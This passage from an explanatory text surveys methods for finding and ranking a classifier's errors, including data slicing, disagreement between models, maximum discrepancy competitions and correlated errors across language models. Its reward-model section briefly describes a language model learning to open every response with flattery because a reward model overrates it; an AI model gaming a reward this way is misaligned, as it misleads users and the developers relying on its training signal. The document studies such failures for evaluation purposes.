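Reading only errors also doesn't show how often the model fails on a particular kind of sentence. The product manager found two misclassified sentences containing the word "Trump" but could not tell whether the model was biased, because those two might be nearly all the sentences with that word or fewer than 1% of them. To find out, she would have needed the correctly classified sentences too.

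### Rules and slices

Automated methods can make that comparison across many groups at once. In *Characterizing Model Errors and Differences*, Bay and Pazzani add a column to the test data that records whether the classifier got each item right. An algorithm then searches for combinations of features associated with unusually high or low accuracy.

Bay and Pazzani tried this on a decision tree that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The tree was 13 percentage points less accurate than average on married people, or 925 additional errors. It was 26 points less accurate than average on people who did earn more than $50,000, or 1,013 additional errors. They measure a rule's impact by the number of additional errors, so every error counts equally.

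The results depended heavily on the search algorithm. C5, a standard program for learning classification rules, kept dividing the data into smaller pieces. It produced many rules that affected only a handful of people and missed both of the rules above. It was also unstable. When Bay and Pazzani ran it on different random samples of the test data, on average 25% of all the rules from any two runs appeared in both. The figure was 54% for STUCCO, an algorithm designed to find differences between groups, so many of its rules still changed with the sample.

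The same procedure can compare two models. The additional column then records whether the two models gave the same answer, so the comparison doesn't require reference labels. For example, two versions of a simple probabilistic classifier agreed on 86% of people overall, but agreement was 18 percentage points lower for people with jobs in transport.

Later work searches for slices of the data on which a model does badly. A small slice can have a high error rate by chance, and a search that tests thousands of slices will find many like this. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, point out that eight tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Their system, Slice Finder, corrects for the number of tests. It also requires a sufficiently large gap between the model's average loss on the slice and on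 the remaining data. This loss grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer, so Slice Finder does not simply count errors.

Slice Finder lists the slices with the fewest conditions first, and among those, the largest first. In one example, again with census data, a model's average loss was 0.41 on 20,000 men and 0.56 on 400 people with doctorates. If both gaps pass the threshold, Slice Finder lists men first, although the model does worse on people with doctorates. Chung and colleagues prefer large slices because these affect overall performance more. This preference is a drawback for someone looking for a rare but dangerous kind of error.

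Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, put the trade-off between size and error into a formula:

score = *α* × (average error in the slice ÷ average error overall − 1) − (1 − *α*) × (number of items ÷ number in the slice − 1)

The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalizes a small slice. The user chooses *α*, the weight on errors. Values of 0.5 or below are of little use for finding problems, because even at 0.5 a slice would have to contain all of the errors to score zero.

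Suppose that 1,000 of the news site's 10,000 comments are sarcastic and 200 are plainly worded threats. Filter A then gets a quarter of each group wrong. With *α* at 0.95, sarcasm scores 3.35 and threats score 1.35, only because there are fewer threats. But the formula accepts any non-negative measure of error, so the site could use the instance-level costs instead, which would give sarcasm a score of 1.10 and threats a score of 21.6.

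However, the search excludes slices that are too small, no matter how harmful their errors are. By default, Sagadeeva and Boehm's method ignores slices smaller than 32 items or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. For the news site, the minimum is 100 comments. If only 40 comments contained a threat with an address, the search would never return that slice, even if the filter missed all 40.

Census data already has columns such as education and occupation. For comments or photographs, someone has to supply such features, or an algorithm has to group similar items and find a name for each group. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites work by Johnson and colleagues showing that the second approach can mislead, because a model that does badly on a discovered group often does not do badly on the full set of items that fit the group's name. For instance, an algorithm might find a cluster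 of misclassified comments that look like football banter, even though the filter handles most football banter well. Before acting on the name, the site would need to collect a broader sample of football banter and measure the filter's error rate on it.

### Categories from a language model

Language models can now do much of the reading and tagging. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses one to sort other language models' errors by cause. For each wrong answer, the analyst model receives the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against that list, and writes a short label for the first major mistake. It then groups the labels into categories, revises the categories as it sees more labels, and assigns every error to one of them.

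Applying the ErrorMap procedure to about 7,000 errors by 83 models on 35 datasets produced 17 categories, together called ErrorAtlas. The largest was leaving out a required element, at 15.6% of errors, followed by misinterpreting the task at 11.5% and faulty logic at 9.1%. Each error counts once in these figures, regardless of how much harm it does.

Sorting errors by cause can lead to different conclusions than sorting them by topic. On three difficult benchmarks that mainly test reasoning and knowledge, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, and many of those were miscalculations or omissions. A developer who tagged the errors only by the subject of the question might have put too much effort into improving reasoning.

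The diagnoses are only partly reliable. A second language model accepted about 91% of them, but when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, a quarter of the pairs described different errors. The common categories were fairly stable. A rerun with a larger sample and reworded instructions reproduced 88% of the original categories, and the differences were mostly among the rare ones. A rerun with a smaller sample and a smaller analyst model reproduced only 52%. Two of the rarest categories, wrongly reporting a mistake and failing to notice one, had no counterpart in either rerun. The absence of a rare category from one of these lists is therefore weak evidence that its errors don't occur, and those errors could be the most harmful.

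ErrorMap also needs the model's written explanations. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out classification tasks in which the model gives only a label, because a label alone contains too little information to diagnose an error. The news site could use the method on a moderation model that explains its decisions, but not on a filter that outputs only "keep" or "remove".

### Regions where classifiers disagree

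Bay and Pazzani's comparison of two models extends naturally to a larger group. In *Controversy Rules*, Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy (2018) search for describable regions of the data where several classifiers disagree. They measure disagreement on each item by the entropy of the classifiers' votes. With five classifiers and two classes, the entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split 4–1 and 0.97 if they split 3–2. A region's score is the average entropy of its items. Each region must contain at least 4% of the data, which rules out tiny regions.

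On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, this score found errors specific to one classifier. Four of the five classifiers were almost perfect, but naive Bayes made 219 errors. The top region contained 384 mushrooms and had an average entropy of 0.385, compared with 0.046 for the whole dataset. If nearly all the disagreements in that region were 4–1 splits, it contained about 205 of naive Bayes's 219 errors in less than 5% of the data. These errors have high impact in the sense that they were avoidable, because comparable models got the same mushrooms right.

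On another dataset, the task was to predict whether a scale tips left, tips right or balances, given the weight on each side and its distance from the centre. The top region, where the classifiers disagreed most, contained scales with a light weight on the left and a heavy weight close to the centre on the right. A small change can tip these scales the other way, so a region can be highly controversial because its items are close calls. Errors on such items have little impact if impact is measured as the distance from a cut-off, as in one of Kang and Mussmann's methods.

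Zeev-Ben-Mordehai and colleagues also tried adding the reference labels to the votes. If all five classifiers give the same wrong answer, the ordinary score for that item is 0, the same as if they were all right. Adding five copies of the reference label splits the votes 5–5 and raises the score to its maximum of 1.

This changed the order of the regions on a dataset of Titanic passengers, where the task is to predict who survived. By disagreement alone, the top region was men in first or second class who had boarded at Cherbourg. With five copies of the label, which make the classifiers' errors count as well as their disagreement, the top region was women over 23 in third class, who had previously ranked fifth.

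None of these scores accounts for how serious a mistake is. Zeev-Ben-Mordehai and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all discrepancies alike and that ordered classes call for different weights. If five versions of the four-grade comment filter split 3–2, the score is the same whether the split is between "acceptable" and "rude" or between "acceptable" and "threatening".

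## Ranking errors by disagreement with other models

Annotators' votes, severity ratings and error categories all require someone to look at the items. Getting another model's answers takes only computing time, so developers can compare a target classifier with other models on far more items than people could read. How they use the comparison depends on whether the items have reference labels.

Developers who have reference labels already know which answers are errors. They can define an error's impact as how avoidable it was and sort the errors by how many peer models got the item right, starting with those every peer model avoided.

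Without reference labels, people can use disagreement between models to choose which items to check, which can reduce how much they have to read. For example, a comment picked at random has a 0.5% chance of being a clear-cut error by Filter A. If Filters A and B disagree on the comment, the chance is between 5% and 50%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

### A simple disagreement score

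A disagreement score can be as simple as an average:

disagreement score = sum of the distances between the target's answer and each peer's answer ÷ number of peers

If the classes have no order, the distance is 0 when two models give the same answer and 1 when they differ, so the score is the share of peers that disagree. For the four-grade comment filter, the distance can be the number of grades between two answers. Developers can also ignore items on which the target's confidence was below a set floor, such as 0.8. Low-confidence answers are close to guesses, and developers can already spot them by their confidence scores.

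The table shows the score for three errors, computed with five peers. The comment about the shift is new, and the other two come from the earlier four-grade example.

| Comment | Filter's grade (confidence) | Reference label | Peers' grades | Peers that avoided the error | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Typical landlord logic." | rude (0.84) | acceptable | 5 acceptable | 5 | 1.0 |
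| "I'll be outside when your shift ends." | acceptable (0.92) | threatening | 3 threatening, 2 acceptable | 3 | 1.8 |
| "You legend, this killed the bug that was murdering my laptop." | rude (0.95) | acceptable | 5 rude | 0 | 0 |

The landlord comment ranks first by the number of peers that avoided the error, but the shift comment ranks first by disagreement score, because three peers gave it a grade three steps from the filter's. The laptop comment ranks last by both measures.

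The score alone doesn't show which model is wrong. If the filter correctly grades a comment as threatening and all five peers grade it as rude, the comment scores 2.0 and ranks above all three errors in the table. A comment that every model grades incorrectly can also have a positive score if their grades differ.

The entropy score that Zeev-Ben-Mordehai and colleagues use to find controversial regions is less suitable for this purpose because it treats all the models alike. The six models split 5–1 on the landlord comment, which gives an entropy of 0.65 whether the odd one out is the target or a peer. They split 3–3 on the shift comment, which gives the maximum of 1. Ranking by entropy therefore places items that divide the whole group above items on which the target stands alone.

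Another measure, which requires reference labels, is better at finding one model's weaknesses. It replaces each answer with a record of whether it was right. It computes the entropy across models for each item, averages this over the items in a region, and subtracts the average entropy of each model's own record in that region. Suppose that in one region four models are always right and the fifth is always wrong. Every item has an entropy of 0.72, and each model's own record has an entropy of 0, so the region scores 0.72. If the five models instead took turns being wrong, each on a fifth of the items, each model's record would also have an entropy of 0.72 and the region would score 0.

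In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a target classifier and three rater models each judge whether an image breaks a written safety policy. If the raters unanimously contradict the target, the image counts as a candidate error by the target. If the raters are split, it counts as ambiguous. The raters then see each other's arguments and reconsider, and three stronger models decide any image on which the raters remain split.

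### The maximum discrepancy competition

The best-known method for choosing items by disagreement is the maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, introduced for comparing image classifiers. They wanted to test classifiers on a far larger and more varied collection of photos than anyone could afford to label. Their solution was to label only the photos on which two classifiers differ most. The procedure has six steps:

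1. Collect a large pool of unlabelled images and run every classifier on all of them.
2. For each pair of classifiers, measure the distance between their two answers on each image.
3. Discard the images on which either classifier's confidence is below 0.8.
4. From the rest, select the *k* images with the largest distances, keeping at most three with the same predicted class.
5. Ask people two yes-or-no questions about each selected image: does it contain the object that one classifier named, and does it contain the object that the other named?
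6. Calculate both classifiers' accuracy on the pair's images, then combine the results for all pairs into one ranking.

The distance between two classes is the sum of the link weights on the shortest path between them in the WordNet hierarchy. A link's weight halves with each level further down the tree, so two classes that share an ancestor only near the top are far apart. For example, "fountain" and "church" are 0.0859 apart, while "drake" and "American coot", both water birds, are 0.0037 apart.

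Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the confidence floor. An image that a classifier gets wrong with low confidence is probably near the boundary between two classes, so developers learn little from it. The pool also contains photos of things outside ImageNet's classes. A classifier is bound to get these wrong, and the errors are informative mainly when it is confident. But the floor also excludes errors that could be serious. If the site applied it to the four-grade filter, a threat that the filter missed with a confidence of 0.7 would never reach a person.

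The yes-or-no questions spare people from choosing among 1,000 classes. If both answers are no, the labellers move on without naming the correct class.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since it used eleven classifiers from 2014 to 2019. The pool contained 168,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. With 30 images for each of the 55 pairs, five graduate students labelled 1,650 images, about 1% of the pool. There were three possible outcomes:

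| Outcome | Share of the 1,650 images |
|---|---|
| One classifier right, the other wrong | 53.5% |
| Both right | 32.9% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% |

Two classifiers that disagree about a photo can both be right, because the photo may contain several objects, such as guacamole in a mortar. In a task with two classes and one correct label per item, exactly one of the two classifiers is wrong whenever they disagree.

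About two-thirds of the selected images exposed at least one error. On average, a classifier was wrong on about 40% of the images chosen for pairs that included it, compared with 15% to 27% of ImageNet's standard validation images. This comparison is rough because the photos and the way of judging answers both differed.

The final ranking had a rank correlation of 0.89 with ImageNet accuracy. VGG16BN and ResNet34 had nearly equal ImageNet accuracies, 73.36% and 73.31%, but finished ninth and eleventh. PNASNet-5-Large ranked third by ImageNet accuracy but seventh in the final ranking.

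Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MAD measures a model's performance only relative to other models. It also assumes that the competing models are reasonably good, since the mistakes it finds are otherwise less meaningful. The WordNet distance doesn't fully match how people think about the classes, and the confidence scores used for the floor lack a firm theoretical basis. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend MAD as a complement to ordinary accuracy.

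### From ranking models to ranking one model's errors

Wang and colleagues built MAD to rank models. It uses the selected images only to decide which of two classifiers is better, and does not identify a classifier's worst mistake. A developer who wants to rank one target classifier's errors would have to change several steps.

The developer only needs to compare the target with each of its peers, so eleven classifiers would require 10 pairs instead of 55, and 300 images to label instead of 1,650. The developer would then keep only the images that the target got wrong, which would be about 120 at the average rate in the experiment.

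Those errors still have to be ranked. MAD selects an image by the distance between the target's answer and a single peer's, so one peer with unusual answers can put an image at the top of the list. Averaging over all the peers, as in the simple score above, reduces this risk. If impact means the distance between the target's answer and the correct class, people also have to name the correct class for images that both models got wrong, which MAD doesn't require. The limit of three images per predicted class adds variety but makes common mistakes look rarer than they are.

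*Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) took a step towards ranking one model's errors. Semantic segmentation means assigning every pixel of a photo to a class, such as "boat" or "person". The procedure compares models in pairs, with one as the defender and the other as the attacker. It groups the photos by the classes the defender finds in them, then selects the photo in each class on which the two models' outputs overlap least. This produces a list of suspected failures for each defender, spread across the classes.

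Yan and colleagues ran ten models on more than 100,000 photos and selected 833. Seven people then drew the correct outlines for those photos. The paper cites an estimate that outlining an object can easily take ten times as long as drawing a box around it.

The selected photos were very difficult for the models. Yan and colleagues scored each model by how much its regions overlapped with the human-labeled ones, where 1 is a perfect match. All ten models scored above 0.6 on the standard benchmark, but about 85% of the scores on the selected photos were below 0.6.

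However, on most of these photos both the defender and the attacker failed. The models also did only slightly better on photos selected for other pairs than on photos selected for their own. The method had mostly found photos that are hard for every model, so an attacker's disagreement was weak evidence that the defender could have avoided the mistake. In the ImageNet experiment, both models were wrong on only 13.6% of the images, and the difference may be due to the task. A classifier gives one answer per photo, while a segmentation model gives thousands, so two segmentation models can easily get different parts of the same photo wrong.

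### Free-form answers

MAD also works for models that write text, if the distance between two responses can be measured. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) measured it with a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They compared eight language models on scientific knowledge, mathematics, writing and coding. For each kind of task they generated 30,000 instructions, and for each of the 28 pairs of models they selected the 10 instructions with the least similar responses. Thirteen postgraduates then picked the better response in each of the 280 comparisons or declared a tie.

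The selection method also penalizes instructions that resemble ones it has already chosen. Without this penalty, four of the ten writing instructions for one pair were for poetry. Similarly, someone who looks for a target's worst errors by sorting only by disagreement may find many versions of one mistake at the top of the list.

Feng and colleagues tested the method by ranking seven of the models on mathematics and comparing the result with their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With 10 instructions per pair, the ranking matched the accuracy order except that the bottom two models were swapped. With randomly chosen instructions, the second-best model came fifth.

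Two models asked for a short story will write different stories, and both may be good. Disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of an error for open-ended instructions than for classification. In the writing tasks, the judges mostly preferred longer and more detailed responses, so many of the "losing" responses were probably just shorter.

*Doc2CI* (2026) examined how often large differences between models are real failures. The models had to turn a description into a configuration file for automatically building and testing software. The study looked at cases where some models' files closely resembled a reference file and others' did not. The low-scoring models had really failed in only 21% of the cases inspected, or at most 37% on the most pessimistic count. These failures included producing a placeholder or plain prose. In many of the other cases, the files expressed the same request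 in different, equally valid ways.

### Reward models

Errors can matter more in a reward model than in most classifiers, because training can multiply them. A reward model scores each response that a language model writes. Developers fit it to human preferences, then train the language model to write responses that score highly. When a reward model compares two responses to the same prompt, it acts as a two-class classifier, and it makes an error if it scores the worse response higher.

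Suppose a reward model overrates responses that open with flattery, and such responses appear in one test comparison in a thousand. The flaw adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, but a language model trained on the reward model's scores may learn to open every response with flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training changes which responses the language model writes, so a reward model that was accurate on the old responses may not be accurate on the new ones. *CriticHack* (2026) documents this problem in a reward model for robots, where average measures hid the errors on the cases that training then amplified.

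Many reward errors are harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines an error's impact by how it changes the true quality that training achieves. It proves that errors have a negligible effect on training if they are on responses that get low scores or that the language model rarely writes at the start of training. Some errors even help. Training can get stuck for a long time on mediocre responses, so a reward model that underrates them can speed up progress.

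Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, applied the MAD idea to ten reward models. They took 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks, rewrote them to be more varied and complex, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. They then rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two reward models A and B and two responses to the same prompt, they define:

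discrepancy = |(A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2)|

If A gives the responses 0.9 and 0.3 and B gives them 0.4 and 0.7, the discrepancy is |0.6 − (−0.3)| = 0.9. The formula measures how strongly the models differ, so the discrepancy can be large even when they prefer the same response. For example, if A gives 0.95 and 0.05 and B gives 0.55 and 0.45, the discrepancy is 0.8 although both prefer response 1.

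For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, Luo and colleagues selected the 10 comparisons with the largest discrepancy, 450 in total. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged which response was better. On a sample of 200 comparisons, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. Two other language models performed about as well, agreeing with the majority 92.5% and 93.0% of the time.

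The best reward model agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its selected comparisons and the worst on 24.9%. These figures measure how often a model was right when it disagreed with another model, so they would all change if the other models changed. The low figure doesn't mean that the worst model is wrong three-quarters of the time in general. When two reward models choose different responses, the judge can side with only one of them, so the average should be close to 50%. Across the ten models it was 49.9%.

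The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark with a fixed set of test items. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last but had done much better on RewardBench 2. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well this model handles unfamiliar and contentious cases. The new ranking hardly changed over five runs with different prompts and responses, while a ranking based on randomly chosen comparisons varied much more.

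One of their examples shows that a large discrepancy doesn't imply a harmful error. The prompt is a question about what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses correctly explain that the other lemmings won't follow and that a 1958 Disney film popularized the myth. The judge preferred the more detailed answer and one of the reward models preferred the shorter one. This error is only a difference of taste between two good answers, but Luo and colleagues see it as part of a bias towards short answers, which could matter if training amplified it.

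Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 comparisons they had selected this way. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. Its scores rose by 4.5 percentage points for mathematics and 7.1 for handling ties between equally good answers, but fell by 1.6 for safety and 5.4 for staying focused on the question. A developer who considers safety errors the most serious might therefore prefer the original model. The researchers didn't fine-tune another copy on 4,500 random comparisons, so the gain may come from the additional data rather than the selection.

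The discrepancy formula doesn't estimate how much training would amplify an error. It treats overrating a bad response the same as underrating a good one, although training pushes a language model towards responses that the reward model overrates. It also uses responses from a mixed pool of language models, and these may differ from what the language model in training would write. To better identify errors that training would amplify, developers could have the language model they are training write the responses, then look for ones that the target reward model scores highly and its peers score poorly.

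### Confusion within an ensemble

A developer without any independent peers can train several copies of one model and measure how much they disagree. Albiero, Mehta and colleagues, in *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models*, study a confusion score of this kind, which requires no reference labels. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, three times on ImageNet from different random starting points. Each time, training consisted of 100 passes through the data. For each image they calculate the score as follows:

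1. After each pass, average the three copies' probabilities for every class.
2. Calculate the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is high if they are spread over many classes.
3. Average the entropy over all 100 passes.

The standard network misclassified about 25% of images with confusion scores below 5 and about 82% of those with scores of 5 or more. For all 18 publicly available networks tested, including some much larger ones, the error rate also rose steeply with the small network's confusion score. Developers can therefore use a small model to find images on which a much larger one will probably fail.

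The confusion score measures how likely an error is, and a likely error need not have a high impact. The score also doesn't separate confident disagreement from shared uncertainty. If one copy is certain a photo shows a car and another is certain it shows a bus, their averaged probabilities are 50% each, the same as if both copies were unsure. Albiero and colleagues describe the most confusing photos as a mix of unusual objects, angles, crops and backgrounds. If a photo is hard for every network, an error on it gives little information about the target in particular. Errors on photos with low scores may be more useful to someone who measures impact by how avoidable an error is, since those photos were easy for the copies.

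They also tried to use the score to improve the network, with a training method that prioritizes the group of images the model does worst on. The error rate on high-confusion images fell from 81.9% to 80.6%, but on low-confusion images it rose from 25.0% to 25.8%. Most images in the dataset have low scores, so the network made more errors overall.

### How well disagreement predicts errors

Ranking errors by disagreement is useful only if disagreement finds errors that the target model's own uncertainty would miss. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this on small language models. Their disagreement score is high when a second model assigns a low probability to the first model's answer. They evaluate a score by estimating the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5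 is no better than chance.

On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the second model's surprise achieved an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The difference was largest for confident errors that the second model didn't share. In one pair of models, the second model's surprise on such errors was about nine times its average in all other cases, while the first model's uncertainty hardly changed.

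Checking whether the two models gave the same answer worked about as well as the surprise score on MMLU, at 0.76, and far better on school maths problems, at 0.90 compared with 0.62. This check takes more compute because the second model has to generate its own answer.

The results depend heavily on the choice of peer. On MMLU, a peer of the same size as the target but from a different developer was as useful as a much stronger one, apparently because models with different training make different confident mistakes. On trivia questions, a stronger peer helped more because it needed facts that the target lacked. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, the surprise score was 0.42, worse than chance, while the target's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

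Near-copies of a model are poor choices for measuring disagreement. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares a language model with copies of itself that store its internal numbers less precisely. Disagreement with these copies was about as informative as the model's own uncertainty, and not measurably more. With the least precise copy, one disagreement score was 0.41, worse than chance, because the copy's nearly random answers differed most from the model's confident ones.

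### Why disagreement might track impact

If five other models all get an item right and the target gets it wrong, a comparable model could have avoided the error. The item probably also has a clear answer, since five models would be unlikely to agree on an answer that people consider a toss-up. The reference label is probably correct too, because the five models arrived at it independently. Sorting the target's errors by how many other models got each item right should therefore put few mislabeled items near the top.

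Checking errors against other models can also expose many questionable labels. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), three other models checked 45,430 apparent failures of a model that answers questions about images. Only 33.1% were kept as likely errors. In 57.8% of cases, a majority of the checking models contradicted a stored label, and the remaining 9.0% were ambiguous. The checking models can be wrong too, so these figures don't prove that most of the labels were bad.

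When a classifier disagrees with other models, the case is more likely to have a clear answer if those models agree with one another than if they are split, and many selection methods mix the two situations. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two experts judged 100 images selected by disagreement and 100 comparison images. The experts disagreed with each other on 24% of the selected images and 17% of the comparison images. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that disagreement selects clear-cut cases. The selected set deliberately included images on which the rater models were split.

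Disagreement is least useful for judging how much harm an error would do, because the peers' answers contain no information about that. All five peers avoid the error on the landlord comment, although its only consequence is an extra click. None of the studies above compares its disagreement scores with an independent measure of harm. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which uses disagreement between language models to look for defects in their output, treats it as strong evidence only that "something deserves a look".

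Developers can supply the missing estimates of how harmful each kind of error is. For example, the news site could decide that missing a threat is 100 times as bad as hiding an acceptable comment, and use the share of peers that contradict the filter as a rough probability that the filter is wrong. The expected harm is then 3/5 × 100 = 60 for the shift comment and 5/5 × 1 = 1 for the landlord comment, so the shift comment, a possible threat, goes to the top of the list. The gym comment from the four-grade example would still score zero however harmful the site considered a missed threat, because the filter's peers all gave it the same wrong grade as the filter.

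## What disagreement misses: errors that models share

Comparing a classifier with other models can't reveal errors that they all make, like the one on the gym comment. In a task with two classes, we can calculate the number of these shared errors from three percentages.

### The share that stays hidden

Because exactly one of two disagreeing models is wrong in a two-class task, adding up a target's and a peer's error rates counts each disagreement once and each shared error twice:

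target's error rate + peer's error rate = disagreement rate + 2 × shared error rate

Solving for the shared errors gives:

shared error rate = (target's error rate + peer's error rate − disagreement rate) ÷ 2

Suppose the news site's two filters each have a 5% error rate and disagree on 4% of comments. Both are then wrong on (5 + 5 − 4) ÷ 2 = 3% of comments. In 10,000 comments, the target makes 500 errors and shares 300 of them with its peer. People who read all 400 disputed comments would find the other 200 but miss the 300 shared errors, which are 60% of the target's total.

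The site can measure the disagreement rate without any labels, but it needs a labelled random sample to estimate the error rates. If two filters disagree on 4% of comments, their error rates must add up to at least 4%, but the total could be far higher. Two filters that never disagree may both be perfect or may make all the same mistakes.

With more than two classes, both models can be wrong in different ways. If one four-grade filter grades a threat as rude and another grades it as abusive, they disagree, and a person who checks the comment will find both errors. Let *w* be the share of items on which both models are wrong but give different answers. The share on which they give the same wrong answer is then:

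(target's error rate + peer's error rate − disagreement rate − *w*) ÷ 2

If *w* is 1% and the other figures stay the same, the filters give the same wrong answer on 2.5% of comments, so 50% of the target's errors are hidden instead of 60%. Adding peers can reduce this share further, because an error stays completely hidden only if every peer gives the same wrong answer. Extra peers help less in a two-class task, where all the models that get an item wrong must give the same answer.

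### Measuring overlap beyond chance

Some overlap is coincidence. If two filters erred independently, each on 5% of comments, both would be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of comments. The 3% overlap in the example is 12 times that.

Error consistency is a common way to correct for coincidental agreement. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains how to calculate and interpret it. It compares the observed agreement, which is the share of items on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, with the agreement expected from two independent classifiers with the same accuracies.

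error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For the two filters, observed agreement is 96% and expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Error consistency is (96 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5) = 0.58, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. Klein and colleagues prove that, when accuracies are equal, this means the filters' errors overlap as much as if one filter had copied 58% of its results from the other and produced the rest independently.

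Estimates from small samples are imprecise. In simulations where the true value was 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. It was wider for classifiers that are almost always right, because they have few errors to compare. A filter with a 5% error rate makes only about 20 errors in 400 comments. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed published comparisons between image classifiers and people, they still found a general gap between humans and machines, but many of the reported differences between classifiers were not statistically significant.

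Error consistency is also hard to interpret when the two models' accuracies differ. Suppose a peer with a 20% error rate repeats all of the target's errors and adds many of its own. Error consistency is only 0.35, which looks like modest overlap, yet comparing the two models would reveal none of the target's errors. The share of the target's errors that the peer also makes is more useful for ranking the target's errors. It is 100% here and 60% in the earlier example.

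Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two further weaknesses. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Their alternative, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula but changes both quantities in it:

- **Observed agreement** is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions.
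- **Expected agreement** is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) ÷ (*k* − 1), where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer and *k* is the number of options.

Suppose two models err on exactly the same 20% of a set of four-option questions and are fully confident in every answer. Error consistency is 1 whatever wrong answers they choose. CAPA is 1 if they always choose the same wrong option and 0.42 if they always choose different ones. Comparing the models' answers would reveal none of their errors in the first case and all of them in the second, so CAPA is more relevant than error consistency to ranking by disagreement.

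### How much current models' errors overlap

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

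Random guessing is a weak baseline for this agreement, because some wrong options are much more plausible than others, and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. Some of the agreement may also come from mislabeled questions, where both models gave the right answer but were marked wrong. Whatever the cause, when both models were wrong, comparing their answers would have missed the error 60% of the time on the four-option questions and 42% on the others.

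Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even after accounting for whether the same company made both. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

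Agreement that comes from ordinary accuracy is easy to mistake for shared errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, grouped 15 language models by how often they gave the same answer. The strongest models clustered together, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But two models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of questions, because they are both right on at least that many. The paper's clustering doesn't correct for this, but Kim's measure and CAPA are designed to.

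Manrique and colleagues found that, on questions some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the 305 multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The researchers conclude that polling several models doesn't make the answers more reliable.

However, disagreement can expose an error even when the correct answer is outvoted. Gemini's accuracy implies 29 errors. Only 5 questions were missed by all 15 models, so at least one peer correctly answered each of the other 24 that Gemini missed. Each of those 24 errors would produce some disagreement, although the disagreement score would be low where most peers made the same mistake.

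The five questions that every model missed also show that a shared error need not be serious. For two of them, the correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", a type of answer that models tend to avoid. A third was about a document that the models hadn't received. Manrique and colleagues classify one of the remaining two as ambiguous and the other as a matter of contested doctrine.

How often a whole panel agrees on a wrong answer depends on the subject. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave several tests to four language models from different developers:

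| Test | Questions | All four gave the same wrong answer | Share of unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition maths) | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 500 | 2 | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 6 | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, up to ten options) | 1,000 | 143 | 70.2% |

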